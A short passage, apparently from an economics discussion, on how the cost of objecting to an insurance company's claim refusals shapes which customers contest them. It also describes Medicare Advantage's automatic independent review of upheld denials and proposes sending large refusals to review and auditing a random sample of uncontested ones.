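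The company has little reason to lower this cost, because each objection a customer doesn't make saves it a $20 review and possibly a payment. But if the cost were removed altogether, customers who knew the refusal was right would lose nothing by objecting. The cost has the same function as the audit fee in Townsend's contract. If an objection cost $20 of the customer's time, the customer's threshold for a $200 claim would be 10%, the same as the company's.

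If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, it has to send the case automatically to an independent reviewer for the second stage, so the patient doesn't have to do anything. The insurance company could apply the same idea earlier by sending every refusal above a certain amount to a reviewer without waiting for a complaint. It could also review a random sample of smaller refusals that nobody contested, to estimate how many customers with a good case had stayed silent.
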